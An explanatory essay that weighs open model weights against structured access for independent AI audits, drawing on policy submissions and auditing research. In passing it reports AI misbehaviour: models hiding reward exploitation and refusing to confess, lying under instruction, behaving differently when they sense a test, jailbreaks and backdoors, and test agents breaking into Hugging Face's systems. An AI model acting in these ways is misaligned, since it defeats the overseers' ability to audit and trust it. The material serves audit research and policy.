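# Open Model Weights or Structured Access: Which Better Serves Independent Audits and Accountability?

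## The two positions and what they disagree about

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against stated criteria, such as whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike or whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon. Auditors' findings depend partly on how much of the system they can see, and people who want stronger outside checks on AI disagree about how to give auditors that access. Some researchers and civil-society groups want developers to publish their models so that anyone can download and examine them. Others want developers to keep the models on their own servers and let auditors examine them through a controlled connection, an arrangement usually called structured access.

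### Weights, openness and audits

Developers mainly publish or withhold a model's weights. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers in those calculations that the model learns in training. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly until the outputs fit the examples better. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, examine what happens inside it and train it further.

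*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists three consequences of publishing weights. Anyone can customise the model, the developer can no longer see how people use it, and users can run it on their own machines without sharing data. The report is about users in general, but each consequence matters to auditors in particular. They can retrain the model to see what it can do, and they don't have to show the developer their tests.

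An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a service. People often call open-weight models "open source", although in ordinary software that term implies access to the material the program was built from.

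An audit is independent when the developer does not control its questions, its methods or the publication of its results. Even an excellent independent audit leads to accountability only if someone must explain and correct what the auditors find, and faces consequences for failing to do so.

Auditors can have very different levels of access to the same model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the levels shown in the table below. In the table, activations are the intermediate values a model computes between input and output, and gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result.

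| Level of access | What the auditor has | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Submitting the same job application under different names and comparing the scores |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | Using the probabilities to guide a search for prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any white-box analysis remotely, without being able to copy the weights | Retraining the model on the developer's servers to see whether a suppressed ability returns |
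| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to retrain | Checking on a downloaded copy whether the activations reveal a user's political views |
| Outside-the-box | Facts about how the developer made and deployed the system | Searching the training data for images of abuse |

Casper and colleagues also listed the audit techniques that each level of access permits. White-box and de facto white-box access permit the same techniques, from gradient-based attacks to retraining, and differ only in that white-box access lets the auditor copy the weights. In principle, then, an auditor can use all of these techniques without holding the weights, but someone has to build a remote service that is both flexible enough for auditors and secure. Casper and colleagues described the design of such a service as an open research problem. They listed outside-the-box information separately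 because holding the weights provides none of it.

The table describes what one auditor can do with one model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at the matter from the developer's side and ranked six ways of releasing a system:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the organisation can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps and watches for harm between them, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
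- **Hosted:** people use it through a website or app, as with ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.
- **Cloud-based or API:** programmers connect their own software to it through an application programming interface, sometimes with the option to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on their own examples.
- **Downloadable:** the weights are available but other components, such as the training data, are not necessarily so. A recent open-weight release is Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published in August 2026, as Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported for the Associated Press.
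- **Fully open:** every component is public. Solaiman's examples include BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built together; the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI are later ones.

Hosted systems give the public black-box access, and an API may add some grey-box information. Downloadable weights give white-box access to anyone with the hardware to run the model, and full openness adds much of the outside-the-box information. De facto white-box access is not a separate step on this gradient. It would require an API far richer than the commercial ones, which a developer would probably open only to selected people. Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access as separate from the technical means of release. A developer can therefore offer a model to the public as a hosted product and give an auditor something close to white-box access to the same model, which is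 what defenders of structured access have in mind.

### The case for structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, gave the fullest early account of structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, was mainly concerned with misuse, but held that the approach should still allow audits. The paper starts from the idea that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work on the right computer. Debates about publication had mostly been about which information to share. Shevlane proposed letting people use the tool while withholding the information, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

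The argument for structured access is that partial disclosure does not work for technology with both good and bad uses. It either leaves users unable to run the model or lets them do whatever they like with it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. The researchers published the model but held back the last piece of code, which produces text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. Once information is released, nobody can take it back or stop the people who have it from sharing it.

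Structured access relies on two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the model, such as training it to avoid dangerous answers. Others are procedural, such as vetting users, monitoring their queries and cutting off those who break the rules. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls by keeping users from training the safeguards away, copying the model or building an imitation from its outputs. Developers can try to apply both sets to software that runs on a user's own machine, but Shevlane thought this would be difficult and preferred to keep models in the cloud.

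This leaves the auditor without direct access to the model's internals, and Shevlane suggested two ways to address that. A researcher could upload a program that carries out an interpretability analysis (a study of how the model's internal computations produce its behaviour), and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Or approved researchers could get deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. Shevlane left open how deep such access could safely go, and whether researchers could study single neurons or only the activity of whole layers. Shevlane's shorter account of the proposal, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, compares the arrangement to privacy-preserving research on health data. It adds that developers could offer checkpoints (copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training), which an auditor who downloads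 only the finished weights does not get.

One objection to structured access is that it lets the developer decide who gets access to what. Shevlane accepted that developers might not be trustworthy judges of this, especially when they have a product to sell, but answered that the decision need not be left to them. Governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests. Independent civil-society bodies could set such standards instead, or a central repository could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who can access each one.

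Shevlane also doubted that publication spreads power as its supporters hope, since it lets each user use the model freely but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. This is a good reply to people who want democratic control over AI, but a weaker one to the argument from audits. An auditor who downloads a model wants access that the developer cannot withdraw, not a say over other users. For auditing, the most important part of the proposal is therefore the outside rule-maker. Shevlane's leading example lacked one, since OpenAI itself decided what people could do with its GPT-3 model.

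In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expected that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. As alternatives, they listed research APIs for auditors, downloads for vetted recipients only, staged release, and rewards for members of the public who report safety failures. But they warned that developers that choose their own auditors can pick friendly ones, and asked governments to consider compulsory audits for large and potentially dangerous models.

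### The case for published weights

Much of the other side's argument is on record because the US government held a public consultation on powerful models with widely available weights. An executive order of October 2023 called for the consultation, and NTIA, which ran it, received 332 comments in early 2024.

Several of the civil-society submissions rely on a 2024 position paper led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In it, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that published weights let outside researchers, auditors and journalists examine a model more deeply. They also argued that publication lets more people examine it, possibly including members of groups whom AI systems harm and whom developers rarely employ. A downloaded copy also stays the same, they wrote, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them, after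 which nobody can repeat an earlier finding. They added that the safety filters on hosted models can block legitimate research, such as a simulation of toxic behaviour online.

In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that weights make some kinds of scrutiny possible, but someone still has to carry it out. Weights don't guarantee information about data sources, labour practices, energy use or what happens once people start using the model. To learn how a bias in the data becomes a bias in the model, researchers also need the data. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index in which developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones, but this correlation may only mean that companies willing to publish weights are willing to publish other things too. The paper's authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which all have an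 interest in open models, though the authors wrote in their own names.

Four US advocacy organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Fair Housing Alliance, quoted the paper's central sentence in *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024). They want independent third parties to audit any system that affects people's rights, but note that auditors often have no direct access to the model or its training data. They wrote that published weights would help significantly, especially together with samples of the data.

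The coalition's examples suggest that the data may matter more than the weights. One is PATTERN, a tool the US Bureau of Prisons uses to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its makers developed it from records of rearrest and return to custody, which partly reflect how the police treat different groups. Another is a score that a Pennsylvania county used to select families for child-welfare investigations. It drew on databases that over-represent people who deal often with government agencies. Both tools are risk scores, not large language models, and the problems with both began with the choice of data. An auditor with only the weights could have measured unequal results but would have struggled to trace their source. The coalition wrote that data, weights and design information were all integral to assessing these tools. It also opposed any exemption from regulation for systems labelled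 "open".

Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) added two arguments in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, a submission from a Washington policy group. People who want to contest an AI system's decision about them may need to know the system's methods, code or data, and more open systems generally serve that need better. Successful open models might also push closed developers to disclose more. But Trivedi and Meysenburg called publishing weights alone insufficient for transparency and agreed with critics who doubt that openness by itself brings oversight. They preferred a common set of rules for all large models, open or closed.

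Nick Garcia, senior policy counsel at the technology policy group Public Knowledge, was less guarded, saying in July 2024 that open models were central to what people know about AI bias, explainability and effectiveness. This is plausible as a description of research up to then, since academics had mostly worked with models they could download. It doesn't show whether they could have learned the same things through a good remote service, because hardly anyone had offered them one.

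The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open source, summarises other submissions in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, said that open weights would let auditors, regulators and civil society help design safety tests. It also said that releasing data and code along with the weights would let outsiders understand completely what a test measures. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes fully open models, likewise stressed the value of examining training data for signs of danger. Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for downloading models, said that open weights contribute to competition, innovation and a broad understanding of AI systems, without making open data or code a condition.

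Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology drafted a joint letter urging the Secretary of Commerce to protect openness and transparency in AI, according to Trivedi and Meysenburg, whose institute signed it alongside 46 other organisations and academics. The passages they quote praise open-source software and dispute the claim that open models make disinformation easier, but do not discuss audits.

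NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to say either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and keep the option of acting later. It listed third-party auditing among the benefits of open weights, but it also recommended that the government encourage audit standards and, if appropriate, require audits for both open and closed models. This suggests that NTIA did not see publishing a model's weights as the only way to get it audited.

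Meta's Llama models made it the most prominent company in favour of publishing model weights. According to the Open Source Initiative, Meta's submission described open source as a way to democratise the benefits of AI, called the spread of American open models a national interest, and asked for common standards for risk assessment. Meta still argues for open release. When it published Muse Glimmer in August 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned against leaving advanced AI under the control of a few companies, institutions or governments. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (Reuters, 2026) reported that more open-weight models would follow soon.

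Muse Glimmer, however, is a lightweight model that runs on a personal computer. Chan reported only that Meta would give developers a way to access its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. If companies publish their small models and keep their strongest ones as services, auditors who depend on downloads will know more about the small models than about the strongest ones, which matter more.

### Four premises

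None of these submissions sets out the whole argument from auditing step by step. When its parts are put together, the argument has four premises and depends on all of them.

1. **A thorough audit needs a model's internals.** If questions and answers were enough, any closed model with a public service would be open to audit already. Casper and colleagues hold that they are not enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in auditing, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and leaves open in which contexts auditors need more.

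2. **Only publication gives outsiders those internals without the developer's consent.** Strictly speaking, publication needs consent too, but only once: the developer gives it to everyone at the same moment and cannot revoke the copies. Under structured access a developer can refuse an auditor, attach conditions or end the arrangement, unless a law or an independent body prevents it. Whether such a body exists, and has real powers, decides how strong this premise is.

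3. **The weights show what has to be audited.** This is where the supporters of openness hedge most, since so many of them ask for data, code or documentation as well. The premise is strongest for questions about what a model can do, and weakest for questions about how it came to be that way or what it does to people once it is in use.

4. **The findings make someone answer.** Anyone who downloads a model can test it and publish the results. The download does not oblige the developer, or a company that has built a product on the model, to reply to those results or to correct anything.

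## Does a thorough audit need the weights?

Not all audits need access to a model's internals, and a copy of the weights is only one way to provide it.

### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why questioning a model is not enough for a thorough audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss failures that only unusual inputs cause, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only after a particular trigger). A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass without fixing the underlying fault. And auditors can't rely on a model to explain its answers, because language models' explanations often don't match the computation that produced the answer.

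An auditor with gradients can calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, which is usually more efficient than trying prompts until one works. Researchers used the gradients of an open model to build some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. An open model can therefore help people audit a closed one, though only for faults that the two share.

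Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models often keep the underlying ability. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor who retrains the model in the same way can find out what it could do if someone stole it, or if the developer let customers fine-tune it.

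Their example of what activations add is a test for political flattery. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers each group gets. Any difference would prove the fault, but the auditor can't learn much from finding none, because the next question might reveal one. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's stated politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to act on, which is much better evidence that it won't flatter them.

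In practice, the test will seldom give such a clear result. When a user states their politics in the chat, a capable model will probably represent that fact somewhere, if only to follow the conversation. Finding it with a classifier shows only that the model could flatter the user, so the auditor still has to compare answers to see whether it does. If the classifier finds nothing, it may just be too simple.

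### How much deeper access helps

Casper and colleagues mainly catalogued what auditors can do with a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access improves audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each probe's size, its level of access to the target model, and the number of queries or examples it could use. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added raw scores or word probabilities, then the activations of the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

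The simplest audit was for fairness. The probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. Deeper access cut the error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool scores men and women differently, for example, mostly needs more test cases.

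In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probe picked out these falsified answers by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the probe received only the model's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC was about 0.50 however many queries it had, since either answer could be genuine. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The resulting average of roughly 0.7 is useful but far from reliable.

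An auditor with a downloaded copy wouldn't need the probe, because they could run the query themselves and compare the answers. This advantage lasts only as long as the developer deploys the model it published. A developer that falsifies answers through a remote service could try to falsify activations too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder.

The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model got the statement wrong under those instructions but right without them. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. The average AUROC scores were as follows.

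| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe thus did slightly better with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, so most of the benefit came from quite modest access. The benefit varied between models, however. From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule that gives auditors enough access to one model could give them too little to another.

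Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, such as a model denying that it knows something after the user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the maximum amount of data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the scores for two of the models were slightly below 0.5. The probes may have learned to detect traces of an instruction to lie rather than lying in general. This drop matters more for real audits than the 0.98, because an auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for.

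These experiments also leave a lot out. The targets in the first two audits were tiny classifiers with five inputs. No probe received the weights or a chance to retrain the target. Everything that helped was an activation or a score, which a developer could supply without releasing the model.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in its training rewards and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team with only an API failed.

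Supporters of open weights can fairly cite this game, but it is weak evidence for publishing weights. The successful teams also had the training data, which most open-weight releases don't include, and only one team was limited to an API.

*AuditBench* is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of a run. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied scraps of text, which the target then continued outside its usual chat format.

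Tools that used activations did worse. On one group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the strongest training against confession they were slightly worse than chat alone. Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of the evidence. In one case an interpretability tool pointed to the format of programming tests, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

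The tools that performed best are only loosely "black-box", because an auditor using them must be able to write the beginning of the model's reply or send text without the markers that separate user and assistant. A developer can withhold those options, just as it can withhold activations.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested more closely when access to a model's internals helps. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some didn't explain it, and some gave a confident but false explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage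 points, and the other interpretability tools gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what internals can add for an ideal auditor:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information the white-box tool provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has from the questions, answers and explanations. If the answers already provide all of this information, I is zero and the internals add nothing. This explains why fairness audits gain so little from access to the internals, and why the case for access is strongest where a model's answers are misleading.

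In all of these games, researchers deliberately implanted the flaws through brief extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that implanted flaws may be easier to find because this training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model.

The best reason to give auditors access to a model's internals may be that models can behave differently when they are being tested. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed passages of the model's written reasoning that mentioned it might be in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this kind of editing.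 Even access to the written reasoning may not be enough. When Anthropic analysed the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

Apollo Research has an interest in deeper access because it would help its own work. Its argument is still good, and it doesn't depend on publishing the weights, since both of these models were closed.

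### Studying internals from a distance

Until recently, outsiders who wanted to study a model's internals generally had to download it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Fourteen used models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine used open models and two used a mixture. By contrast, five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' behaviour used only an API.

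The sample leans towards company research, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. But the fourteen papers show that interpretability research is possible on unpublished models if researchers have the right access. Academics mostly lacked that access. Seven interviewees said that access had largely determined which projects they could do, and some complained that the best downloadable models were too weak to show the behaviour they wanted to study.

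Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers offer research APIs with output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models. Their list of core features did not include activations, although they thought access to internals might become essential as interpretability matured.

The complaint about weak models is now out of date, since Meta released Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, in 2024. But few people have the hardware to study a model that large. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips just to run. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, although much stronger open models were available. Publishing the largest models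 had therefore changed very little for many researchers.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation funds, tackles this by running researchers' experiments for them. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* places the project at Northeastern University and its computing on a cluster called DeltaAI. The process has four steps:

1. The researcher writes an experiment on their own computer with a programming tool called NNsight. It might read the activations at one layer, or replace them with other values.
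2. NNsight doesn't run the experiment at once. It records the operations, and the points at which they connect to the model's calculations, in a small file.
3. NDIF's servers, which already have the model loaded, run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the chosen points.
4. The servers send back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave a version of Llama an unfinished sentence about truth and increased the activation of three neurons, the single units that make up a layer. The model then completed the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". The same system can also compute gradients and run training loops that adjust weights. Many researchers can share one copy of a model, because each person's changes apply only to their own experiment. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European service for the same kind of remote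 work.

NDIF is close to the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues described, and it is good evidence that such access works. But the language models listed on its website, including Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, are all open-weight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, though they consider it technically feasible for companies to offer it. They also mention Garçon, a similar system that Anthropic has had for years but kept for its own researchers, who can use it to inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster.

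### Keeping the weights from leaking

A developer that offered this sort of access would have to ensure nobody could rebuild the model from the results. Casper and colleagues point out that a ban on sharing weights doesn't guarantee this. Other outputs can be used to reconstruct the weights, while a small sample of the weights is fairly harmless.

The reason is simple algebra. The main step in a layer multiplies a list of incoming values, x, by a grid of weights, W, to produce new values, y:

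y = Wx

If an auditor can see both x and y, each pair gives them a set of equations about W. With as many sufficiently different pairs as there are values in x, they can solve for every weight in the grid without being given any of them.

To do that for a whole model, though, they would have to download about as many numbers as the model has weights. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, therefore proposes limiting how much data users can take out. Most experiments need only a few results, and Bau estimates that the limit could be low enough that copying a very large model would use up all users' combined allowance for months or years. The limit wouldn't protect secrets that can be learned from less data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outsiders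 may be able to infer a model's size and parts of its design from output probabilities alone.

Casper and colleagues suggest handling risky requests case by case, with developers able to object to a particular analysis and someone ruling on the objection. Auditors could also develop their methods on a mock version of the model, with complete access to it, and submit the finished code to run on the real one. For work that no API can safely support, they propose secure rooms on the developer's premises, where auditors could have unrestricted access without taking anything away. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. Secure rooms are more flexible than an API, but auditors have to travel to them, which would be hard for small organisations.

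Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that a developer that hosts the API can in principle watch everything an evaluator does, and the evaluator has only the developer's word that it isn't keeping records. Some people who write tests therefore won't run their private questions on closed models. Auditors avoid this problem when they use a downloaded copy.

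A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove what code it ran, may let auditors test a model without being given its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Anthropic put a model into the enclave, and the institute put in a set of biology questions. Anthropic could read the code that ran the test but not the questions, and the institute could not access the model itself. The run took less than two hours. The trial covered only questions and answers, and a study of the model's activations would be more technically demanding. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must probably become more efficient and less cumbersome before developers can use them reliably at scale.

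## Who decides which outsiders may look

Remote services, secure rooms and enclaves can let auditors examine a model closely, but under structured access the developer usually decides which auditors get access. The developer may also influence what they ask and what they publish, so even an auditor with full access to the model could lack independence.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes two audits of hiring software over which the vendors kept some control. HireVue hired a consulting company to audit one of its assessments of job candidates and controlled the audit's scope. The auditors reviewed documents about the assessment but did not test its data or models themselves. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics helped its auditors decide which questions to ask, and its contract with them limited what they could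 share. Deeper access would have improved HireVue's audit, but HireVue would still have decided what was audited and who could read the results.

### What independence requires

Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes from outside AI, ranging from nursing-home inspections to audits of company accounts. All gave auditors some access to confidential information. The schemes differed most in who chose and paid the auditor, and some of Raji and colleagues' best evidence is about this difference. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected company did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

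Raji and colleagues therefore wanted a regulator or accrediting body to choose AI auditors, or a central fund to pay them. They also proposed an oversight board for auditors, modelled on the one the US created after the Enron scandal to supervise the accountants of listed companies. The board could set the scope of audits, discipline bad auditors and bar all auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

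Access would become a normal part of auditing instead of a favour. It need not expose trade secrets, and the US standards agency already tests companies' face-recognition software through a controlled connection. Auditors would need accreditation, but Raji and colleagues wanted it to be open to journalists, law firms and advocacy groups as well as academics. Auditors would also need protection from retaliation. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements. A public register would hold at least a summary of every audit, so that companies couldn't hide bad results.

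Most of this evidence comes from industries very unlike AI, and Raji and colleagues call their selection incomplete. They also warn that the parts may depend on each other, so access may matter only when the auditor is independent.

### Access by invitation

Some developers run programmes that offer outside researchers free credits or deeper access to released models, and the developer decides who gets in. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, complained that these programmes often don't tell applicants they were rejected, and that knowing someone at the company seems to help. Their evidence came from informal discussions among colleagues, so it can't show how common these problems are. Still, they are reasons a critic of a company might not bother to apply.

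OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI vets the members, commissions their work and decides who does what. Some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy for people who report security flaws supports their right to publish but requires them to give notice first and asks them to coordinate the timing.

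Specialists in testing AI models, such as Apollo Research and METR, get access to some models before release, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

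The discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, gives some idea of how evaluators handle their dependence on developers for access. A METR employee wrote that METR normally describes its access in its reports and isn't very adversarial with developers day to day. The employee guessed that if METR lacked the access it needed to an unreleased model, it would complain privately and wait until the release to say so publicly. Another participant thought it reasonable for METR to keep special access quiet, since other organisations might pester the developer for the same. Others objected strongly. These are personal opinions, but evaluators with a legal right to access would not need to have this argument.

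Government institutes have more influence. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safeguards, with details of the design and known weaknesses. The institutes have published some of their findings, including a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.

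However, a developer can decline a voluntary agreement, and governments choose what their institutes look for. The US refocused its centre on national security in 2025. An advocacy group that wants to know whether a model discriminates against tenants can't count on such an institute to find out.

Governments can also restrict access. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One participant in the forum discussion wrote that outsiders might now need government approval to use a developer's non-public models.

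### How much access is "appropriate"

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define what is appropriate for each kind of test. It refers to three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each standard.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Matching standard | When it might suit |
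| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Black-box, including written reasoning and versions without safety training | Minimal, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a list of safeguards | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Grey-box, including output probabilities and fine-tuning | Substantial, such as detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | State of the art | Significant jumps in ability |
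| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More innovative | Very large jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer the second level now. Even the first level gives more access than an ordinary account, because the evaluator can switch off the safety filters and see what the model would do without them.

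Evaluators also need enough time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to use tests they already have, and can't design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. During longer access, though, the developer may change the model so much that it releases something different from what the evaluators tested.

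The three levels are Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the code, based on what companies have disclosed. They cover the model access, information and time an evaluator gets, but not who picks the evaluator or controls the report. A developer could give a friendly evaluator access at the third level and keep the findings private.

### METR at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident, on terms set out in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents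 had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded several important subjects, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

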